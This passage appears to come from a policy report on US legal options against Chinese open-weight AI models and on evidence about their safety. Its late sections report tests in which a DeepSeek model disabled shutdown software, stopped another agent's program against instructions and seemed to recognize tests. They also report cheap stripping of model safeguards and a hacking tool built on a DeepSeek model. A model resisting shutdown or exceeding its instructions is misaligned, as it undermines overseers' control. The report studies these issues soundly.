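| ICTS rules | A foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, and an undue or unacceptable risk | The developer's own service, American hosts, and products built on the model | Copies already downloaded, and possibly all published weights |
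| Emergency economic powers | An unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | Payments to the developer and contracts with it | Informational materials, and weights that need no contract |
| Trade-commission orders | An unfair act, such as theft of trade secrets, that injures an American industry | Physical imports | Downloads |

### Federal purchasing and the order against DeepSeek

The government has the most freedom when it decides what to buy for itself. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software from their systems. Congress then created a standing procedure for such orders in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

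Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains how the government issues these orders. A council of agencies investigates a supplier and recommends excluding it from future purchases, removing its products from federal systems, or both. The supplier has 30 days to reply. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. The supplier can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of being notified of an order. The procedure went unused for years until the first order, against the Swiss software company Acronis, in September 2025.

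Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026. The government made it public on 19 October, in a notice that appeared in the Federal Register the next day. The order's text, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

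Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. DeepSeek collects personal information when users open accounts, and whatever they type may go to China, where the government has broad authority to access private companies' systems. An official who pasted a draft contract into the app could expose it to Chinese intelligence. These are good reasons to keep the app off government computers, but they don't apply to a copy of the weights that an agency runs on its own machines.

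The claim relevant to a local copy is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The research described alongside that claim found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the model. CAISI's hijacking tests would have been stronger evidence, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* also notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models.

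An agency can ask for an exemption, a partial waiver or more time. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, the agency must identify the product, explain why it needs the exception (for example, to avoid disrupting essential work) and describe any other steps it will take to reduce the risk. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, approves or rejects each request. The secretary must review the whole order every year.

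Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to apply. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, almost a month before the public notice. Agencies presumably received the order directly, but a supplier that first heard of it in October was too late to ask its agency to apply.

The order for civilian agencies doesn't cover their national-security systems. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the civilian order is broader because it includes products that others developed using DeepSeek.

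### Why a contractor can't avoid the order by using American servers

Suppose an American company maintains a benefits database for a civilian agency. Its engineers use a coding assistant that a Denver startup made by further training DeepSeek's weights, and an American host runs the assistant in Virginia. No data goes to China, and DeepSeek receives no money. The company would probably still breach its contract by continuing to use the assistant for this work.

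A supply-chain order applies to a supplier and its products, wherever the products run. Under the 2018 act, an order can cover cloud services, software with "embedded or incidental" information technology, and the processing of information on federal or non-federal systems (Mayer Brown, 2026). An order can therefore apply to products on a contractor's own computers.

A standard clause in federal contracts then passes the duty down to every subcontractor. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. When an order might affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they have supplied or used anything it covers. *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley published by The Legal 500, adds that a contractor that finds such a product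 must report it within three business days and may no longer use DeepSeek's products in civilian agency contracts.

A rule that ignores server location is easier to enforce, because officials don't have to inspect every contractor's network. It also covers the hijacking risk, which doesn't depend on where the model runs. But it excludes even a well-secured local copy, based on evidence that is mostly about data going to China.

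It isn't clear how far "developed using DeepSeek implementations" extends. The phrase surely covers R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained in 2025 to remove Chinese censorship. It might also cover ordinary software written partly with DeepSeek's help. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* describes the order as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, a contractor would have to know which AI assistant each of its programmers used, possibly years ago. Gabrielle Hempel of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the wording raises serious questions about how companies can trace where their software came from.

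The meaning of "use" is just as uncertain. After the Acronis order, the National Law Review warned that contractors had to guess what counts as prohibited use until the government clarified the clause. A strict reading would cover a contractor's accountant using DeepSeek to summarize a federal invoice.

The reasonable inquiry is also fairly light, because the contract clause defines it as a search for information the contractor already has and expressly doesn't require an audit. If a supplier hides a model's origin, its customers could therefore make this inquiry and still not know where the model came from. When Cursor launched Composer 2, for example, it did not tell customers that the model was built on Kimi.

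The order names only DeepSeek, so it does not cover Composer 2. A contractor that removes DeepSeek V4 Pro from its systems can replace it with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 without breaching the order, though GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models, so officials were concerned about more than DeepSeek. The procedure deals with one supplier at a time, and the order against DeepSeek came a year and a half after R1's release.

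The order also does not restrict private companies and individuals outside federal work, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It might have some wider effect, since the Federal Communications Commission must reflect the council's specific determinations in its list of communications equipment and services it considers a security risk. But that list is poorly suited to an AI model.

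### Beijing's reply

On 20 October, China's commerce ministry called the measures "discriminatory", demanded that the United States revoke them and promised to take "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. The ministry also argued that the United States was disregarding understandings between the two countries' leaders and should use the countries' new dialogue on AI instead. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security.

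The order discriminates by origin in the sense that Mullin's main argument rests on Chinese law and would apply to any company in China. But governments usually claim the right to choose suppliers they trust, and China has not joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, so it has no treaty right to sell to American agencies on equal terms. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* points out that Beijing also screens every model before a company can offer it to the Chinese public. The complaint of discrimination is stronger when it concerns evidence, because if the worry is insecure models, Washington could have set a security test and excluded any that failed.

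The dates planned for Xi's visit fell within the three months between signing and publication. Officials may have waited to avoid a quarrel, but they have not explained the delay.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress can name several developers at once without the council's recommendation. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 already bans DeepSeek from Pentagon systems, and the Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 names more Chinese developers.

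The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 in June (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December negotiators were finishing a compromise between the two and expected to release it within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). They had agreed to attach three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. As of 5 December the final text was not public, so it was unclear whether the provision on Chinese developers had survived.

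If it does, it will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century. A longer list of names would make it harder for the Pentagon to swap one Chinese model for another, but it would still miss any developer that became important after Congress wrote the list, as happened with Moonshot in late 2025.

### The Entity List

Officials often propose the Entity List when they want to punish a Chinese technology company. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe it acts against American security or foreign policy. The company's American suppliers then need export licences, which officials usually refuse.

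The committee approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration then held back because it feared escalating tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Such approval normally leads to a listing, so the administration's decision to ignore it was political.

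Listing DeepSeek might have made it harder for the company to get chips for its next model, but it would not have stopped Americans from using the current one. *Regulate, Don’t Ban* calls the proposal to use export controls against imports a "puzzling idea".

A listing does little to stop Americans from using a company's models, as Z.ai's case shows. The Commerce Department listed the company, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. Since then, Hugging Face has used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate a break-in, and the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu models, according to Just Security. A listing may still deter some cautious customers. A bank's compliance department, for example, may avoid any supplier on a government blacklist, whether the law restricts exports or imports.

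### The ICTS rules

The Commerce Department's powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) fit the problem much better, because they cover what comes into the country. President Trump created them by executive order in 2019. The department can prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using a technology that meets two conditions. It must have been designed, developed, made or supplied by a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. It must also pose an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

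Moonshot easily meets the first condition because it is in Beijing. The second depends on how users access the model. If an American firm sends customers' requests to Moonshot's servers, it exposes their data to China. If an American host runs the weights itself, the data isn't exposed in this way, and the department would need evidence of some other danger from the model.

One possible precedent is the department's use of these powers in June 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence. The department didn't have to show that Kaspersky had misused its access. It judged the access itself to be the risk, because antivirus software can read and change almost anything on a computer. Just Security suggests that officials could designate Moonshot based on ties to Chinese security services.

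The Kaspersky ban is an imperfect comparison. It did not punish people who kept using the software, but after 29 September 2024 the company could no longer send them updates, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded copy of Kimi K3 needs no contact with Moonshot and will work as well in five years as it does today. Antivirus software also has deep access to the computer, while a model has only the access its user gives it, so a chatbot with no tools can't open or change files.

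The other precedent is the connected-vehicle rule of January 2025, which covers a whole category of technology. It bans certain Chinese and Russian software from the systems that connect a car to the outside world or drive it automatically, starting with model year 2027. Carmakers have to certify that they comply, so officials don't have to search for the software. A similar rule for AI might require hosts and software companies to certify that no Chinese model runs inside products for power stations or hospitals. It would cover future Chinese developers as well as existing ones such as Moonshot, and officials could use CAISI's tests to help decide which uses are too risky.

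But the connected-vehicle rule exempts open-source software if anyone can read, change and redistribute its source code and nobody has turned it into a proprietary product. Officials included the exemption because carmakers rely heavily on open-source code written by contributors in many countries. Whether open weights deserve the same treatment is debatable. Users can change and share them, but nobody can read billions of numbers and find a hidden behaviour the way a programmer might find one in source code. That is a fair reason for a stricter AI rule, though a company could quote the vehicle rule's exemption in its defence.

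A category rule would also have to define a Chinese model, an issue that has already come up with Composer 2. If any Chinese contribution is enough, the rule will cover many American products whose makers may not know what is in them. If the rule requires a mostly Chinese contribution, companies can avoid it by training the model a little longer, and the extra training might not remove a flaw in the base model.

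Even a well-written rule would do little to stop people from running a model on their own machines. The power extends to "use", but officials would have to find those users. The Commerce Department didn't try this with Kaspersky's customers, even though their paid accounts would have made them easier to find.

### Emergency powers and the exception for information

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the president can prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists. When Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies over distillation, he was probably thinking mainly of IEEPA.

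Congress put a limit on the act in 1988 and widened that limit in 1994. The president may not use the act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The law's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs, and the exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress wanted to let Americans read books and watch films from countries under sanctions.

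Two federal judges applied the exception to TikTok in 2020, after President Trump tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app under IEEPA. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, but the judges blocked the ban because users' videos were informational materials and shutting down the app would indirectly stop people from sharing them. President Biden withdrew the ban in 2021, before any appeals court ruled on the question.

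No court seems to have decided whether model weights are informational materials. A file of numbers that a company publishes for anyone to copy resembles a CD-ROM. The government could reply that people run a model more than they read it, and that Congress meant to protect the exchange of ideas, not programs that break into networks. The Treasury's sanctions rules also deny the exception to materials that don't yet exist at the time of the transaction. Published weights already exist, while a chatbot writes each answer on request. The exception may therefore protect a download of the weights better than it protects DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China.

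The exception matters for the ICTS rules too, because Trump based his 2019 order on IEEPA. If weights are informational materials, the Commerce Department can't ban their import under those rules either. The restrictions on Kaspersky and connected cars raised this problem much less directly, because few people would call an antivirus program or a car's modem a publication.

A court might also ask whether any foreign person still has an interest in weights that anyone can copy. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not use IEEPA against some of the programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. Nobody could own, change or switch off those programs, so the court decided they weren't anyone's property. Moonshot can't recall its weights, but it claims rights over them through its licence, so the government has a better argument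 against Kimi than it had against Tornado Cash.

Because of that licence, ordinary sanctions could also remove K3 from the largest hosts without a ban on the weights. Those hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large American host couldn't make or keep that agreement, so it would have to drop the model or break the licence. Smaller hosts need no agreement and might continue, though many would worry about the legal risk. Sanctions would give officials much less hold over hosts of DeepSeek's R1, because its MIT licence requires no separate agreement or payment.

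### Trade-commission orders for stolen technology

A trade case is one possible remedy if the complaint is that Chinese developers copied American models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that the government shouldn't use national-security powers to enforce a company's intellectual property rights, and that Anthropic should instead go to the US International Trade Commission. The commission can order customs officers to keep out imports that infringe patents or rely on stolen trade secrets, and can order companies inside the country to stop selling them.

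Anthropic would first have to prove its claim, and Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the same article, thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have mattered. Because of the June shutdown, customers had used Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used earlier American models, but Anthropic would need to show which ones and how.

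It is also unclear whether distillation is theft of a trade secret. Anthropic keeps its weights secret but sends the model's answers to paying customers. A customer who trains a rival model on those answers breaks the terms of service, but isn't necessarily stealing a secret. Evidence of fake accounts and proxy networks would help Anthropic's case, since the law treats obtaining secrets by deception more harshly than studying a product bought openly. Anthropic would also have to show that the imports threaten to substantially injure an American industry.

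The biggest obstacle is that the commission can act only against imported "articles". In 2015 the appeals court that reviews its decisions ruled that the word means physical things. A company had made digital models of patients' teeth in Pakistan and sent the files to Texas, where a partner used them to print dental aligners. The commission ordered the companies to stop sending the files, and the court held that it had no power to do so. Under that ruling the commission could stop a traveller from bringing Kimi K3 through customs on a hard drive, but it couldn't stop a host in Texas from downloading the same 1.56 terabytes. Its orders to companies inside the country have the same limit, so it couldn't use them against American hosts.

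A case would also typically take about a year and a half. Because the capability lag is around six months, the developer would probably have replaced the disputed model before the commission ruled.

Sanctions can be faster. On 19 October, the day the DeepSeek order became public, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets, including a company founded by former Google engineer Linwei Ding and a venture capital firm that had funded it. A jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing secrets from Google, but a court partly overturned the conviction in August. The prosecution only partly succeeded even though the government had much more evidence about Ding than it has published about Moonshot.

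### Free speech and the TikTok ruling

Congress could remove most of these obstacles with a new law. It could amend IEEPA's exception for information or give the trade commission power over downloads, but any new law would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

As a foreign company operating abroad, Moonshot has no First Amendment rights, but the Americans who download, host or study its models do, including the right to receive ideas from other countries. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. Addressees only had to return a reply card, but the Court thought many would be afraid to do so.

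Whether a file of model weights counts as speech is an open question. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads weights for an explanation of ideas, although researchers study them and publish altered versions. In 2001 another appeals court ruled that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

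If courts treat weights similarly, the government's reason for a restriction will matter a great deal. A rule against models that can attack computer networks targets what the models do, so judges would probably ask whether it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The government often passes that test. A rule against models that repeat Communist Party talking points targets the views they express, and courts almost always strike down such rules. Just Security proposes a testing standard that includes "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" alongside hijacking and backdoors. The ideological criterion may be reasonable in a voluntary standard or a list of what agencies will buy for their own staff. In a binding rule on private companies, it could lead courts to strike down the sound security provisions as well.

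The closest precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in January 2025. A 2024 law barred American app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened free speech, but upheld it. TikTok collected sensitive data about some 170 million Americans, Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand that data over, and the Court found that this concern alone justified the law. It did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might secretly manipulate what users saw.

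The ruling supports a law against DeepSeek's app, which also sends Americans' data to a company under Chinese jurisdiction. It confirms that Congress can restrict a foreign service by putting duties on the American companies that distribute it. The existing TikTok law wouldn't be enough, however. It lets the president designate other apps under a foreign adversary's control, but only if users can see content that other users post, which chatbots generally don't allow.

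The ruling helps the government much less when a model's weights are on American servers. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers sends nothing to Beijing, so the government couldn't use the argument that persuaded the Court. It would have to rely on security flaws, hacking ability or hidden influence. The Court has not ruled on any of those grounds for an AI model, and it stressed that its decision was narrow. Evidence like CAISI's hijacking tests would probably matter more than where the developer is based.

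A restriction that survives in court may still not be enforced. Three days after the ruling, Trump took office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law. He extended the reprieve repeatedly while he negotiated a sale.

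## Autumn 2026: evidence on the use and safeguards of Chinese models

A case for restricting Chinese models needs evidence of how much Americans depend on them and how dangerous they are. Officials had little evidence of either when they argued over Kimi K3 in July. Tests and disclosure studies provided more in September and October. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models.

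### The House investigation

The House committees on Homeland Security and on China opened their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and later added the delivery company DoorDash. The inquiry covers Chinese open-weight models in consumer platforms, business software and systems that hold sensitive data, according to the Homeland Security committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

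Investigators requested documents and briefings from the three companies and read their written answers and internal evaluation records. They also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and held closed roundtables with agencies and academics, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Some of the material is in a classified annex, which outsiders can't check. Both chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are Republicans.

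They reached five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and quality.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the training data.
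4. Beijing deliberately uses open-weight releases to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they gave away.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

The evidence is strongest on what companies use and why. It gets thinner on Beijing's motives and on hidden dangers in the models.

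### What the companies said

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere had built Composer 2 on Kimi, as was already publicly known.

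The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which was cheap and spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Their own evidence fits the comparison poorly. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash estimated it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Six months of engineering is inconvenient, but it involves no physical work on cell towers. The comparison works better for tracing, which is harder with models than with equipment. An inspector can find a Huawei radio by looking at the tower, while a company may not know that the software it bought contains a renamed Qwen model.

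All three companies said they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones, but the ratio depends heavily on which models are compared. In July, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, an average job in one test battery cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable system, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable. Fable cost nearly 70 times as much as DeepSeek's system but less than three times as much as K3, the Chinese model closest to it in ability. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) points out that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run a model on its own hardware.

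The lack of an American alternative is easier to establish. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models.

### How much use is there?

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But it also means that there is no invoice or contract to reveal the use, so the committees could not measure how much use goes untraced. The three companies they chose as illustrations can't show how common the practice is.

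Chinese models reportedly accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an engineer may download six models and keep one, and one downloaded copy can serve 80,000 conversations a day.

Traffic through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, measures use more directly. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that its American customers requested went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. Rogin and Frankel write in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models handled close to 60% of all OpenRouter's tokens, almost triple their share in January. Much of the growth came in June, when use of the top Chinese labs' models tripled and use of the top American labs' models rose by two-thirds. The two groups had been about level in May,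 so the Chinese labs would have had about 64% of the two groups' combined traffic in June.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models, and its figures leave out two large groups. The first is companies such as DoorDash when they run downloaded weights on their own infrastructure. The committees warn that, because of this gap, spending data from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" Chinese models' reach. The second is everyone who deals directly with an American developer, from a bank with an OpenAI contract to a student using ChatGPT. Leaving out this second group makes Chinese models look more popular than they are, and nobody knows which omission is bigger.

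Counting tokens also gives a cheap bulk job the same weight as a valuable one. Closed models received 96% of customer spending on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That share has probably fallen since the Chinese surge, but it shows that traffic and spending can differ greatly. The OpenRouter data are good evidence that Chinese models have become a normal choice for American developers, but they don't show that 60% of American AI use is Chinese.

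### Beijing's motives and the models' dangers

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release for the investigation, accuses China in its title of trying to get American companies "addicted". Some documents support the chairmen's accusation. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". New licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements are also consistent with the accusation.

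These documents show what some officials want, but Moonshot and DeepSeek may publish weights for other reasons. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, studied more than 6,000 company filings with Chinese regulators and concluded that private companies, more than the state, drive development. A Chinese company that wants foreign customers has good commercial reasons to publish its weights, since customers who can run the model on their own computers don't have to trust a server in China. American companies can become dependent on Chinese models whether or not anybody planned it, so the policy problem remains even if the chairmen are wrong about motive.

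The chairmen base their claims about copying on the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, which also judged that Beijing was probably aware of the distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described the agencies' claims as "still contested allegations" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The committees also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs. If that is right, Chinese labs get some of their help through ordinary purchases from suppliers that Congress could regulate.

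Uren finds the section on risk "a bit handwavy", and I think most readers would agree with him about its central claim.

Ordinary tests can't refute the warning that they may miss a danger, and the warning applies to American models as well. DoorDash responds by treating every model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checking that nobody has altered the model files, and relying on overlapping guardrails.

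The committees have firmer evidence about what attackers can do with the models. They report that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model costs an estimated $4,400 and cuts its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. They also describe an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These dangers are serious, but they come from criminals who hold copies of the weights, so Airbnb would not make Korean banks any safer if it stopped using Qwen.

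### The recommendations

The chairmen make twelve recommendations. Yeni Şafak reports that these would bar Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, whereas the civilian order covers only DeepSeek. They would also remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and prohibit spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. Agencies could apply for narrow waivers. The bans would not affect most private use, including Airbnb's assistant.

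To find out where the models are used, the chairmen want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi from a bill of materials on the day Composer 2 came out, if Anysphere had filled it in honestly.

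The most ambitious proposal is a national programme to build American open-weight models. The government would offer developers public computing power and shared testing facilities, and federal agencies would be the first big customers. Developers would also get lawful access to American frontier models for training, which amounts to legal distillation. Uren likes the programme but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate that part. The programme follows more directly from the committees' evidence than the bans do, because the companies said they chose Chinese models for price and flexibility. However, it would do nothing about hacking, since hackers could strip the safeguards from a strong American open-weight model as easily as from a Chinese one.

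### What Chinese developers publish about safety

A company choosing a Chinese model will usually find no published safety tests from its developer. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

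The researchers read model cards, release notes and technical reports. They counted a result only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model, on matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that the developer had trained the model to be safe. They also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, as Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains.

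That last rule pushes the percentage down. A developer that tests only its flagship and then releases it in eight sizes scores one out of eight. The 857 releases also include 116 research models. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by their percentages. It gives no comparable figure for American developers, who publish safety reports for some major releases but also release many small variants. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together, a result more telling than the percentages.

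Chinese developers may test their models for safety without publishing the results. DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks internally. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and recruits companies to take part through an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Unpublished results are of almost no use to American buyers, so CAISI and a few independent groups have to repeat the tests.

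### Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek

One of those groups, Fangcun AI, is a Beijing organization whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October it ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent, in particular whether it exceeds its instructions, evades oversight or manipulates people. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

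The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas.

The model still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests that included a warning of imminent shutdown. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. Operators can therefore prevent most of this behavior with one instruction, but a safeguard that depends on them remembering to include it isn't very good. In a separate, long-running task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

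Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in ordinary use. The group also used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks. These results concern what an agent does on its own initiative and don't show whether the model would help a criminal who asks for an exploit.

### Moonshot's filtered model

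Moonshot tried to limit criminal use of Kimi K3.1 Pro by changing how it trained the model. When it introduced the model in late October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept the general coding material. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the removal scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

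The filtering therefore lowered the hacking score of Moonshot's new model by 9.5 points, or about a tenth, but the model still outperformed its predecessor.

Moonshot's filtering is harder to undo than trained refusals. Removing refusals from a model exposes abilities it already has, while an attacker who wants to undo the filtering has to supply the missing training. But hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a model that is excellent at finding and fixing bugs can often work out how to exploit them, and a coding model that couldn't find bugs would not sell.

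Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This promise is weaker than it sounds, because the frontier is mostly American and each stronger model from Anthropic or OpenAI raises the level that Moonshot allows itself to publish. The timing suggests Moonshot may have had regulators in mind, since a week earlier Beijing had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws.

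### What China's framework requires

China published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. The national committee for cybersecurity standards wrote it under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Most of the risks it lists are familiar to American safety researchers. It warns that models may acquire permissions or resources without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. It also covers agents that can run programs and handle files, whose bad decisions can cause real damage if monitoring is weak.

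But the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability, according to SemiAnalysis. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. Remler explains that developers must register public-facing AI products and pass a security assessment before offering them, and that the rules require output to "reflect socialist core values". The registry is also a poor way to track capability gains. It generally lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry, and Qian found that few developers refile when they update a model. The registry can therefore miss updates like GLM-5.3, which more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation scores on the same base.

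Beijing may tighten its rules on open models. Its standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek-R1, yet the releases have continued. For now, Chinese developers that test models for hacking ability before release do so mostly by choice. The American federal review is also voluntary, though American developers have seen that the Commerce Department can act against a company that displeases it.

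### Is the safeguards gap narrowing?

Chinese labs are clearly taking safety more seriously in some respects. CAISI's 2025 tests found DeepSeek's agents far easier to hijack than American ones. In 2026, CAISI failed to hijack GLM-5.2 with the public attacks it tried, though NIST still rated the model less robust than closed American ones. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in stages and announced an investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) calls this investment a billion-dollar bet. Moonshot gave up some performance for safety, which is a greater sacrifice for a company than publishing a policy document.

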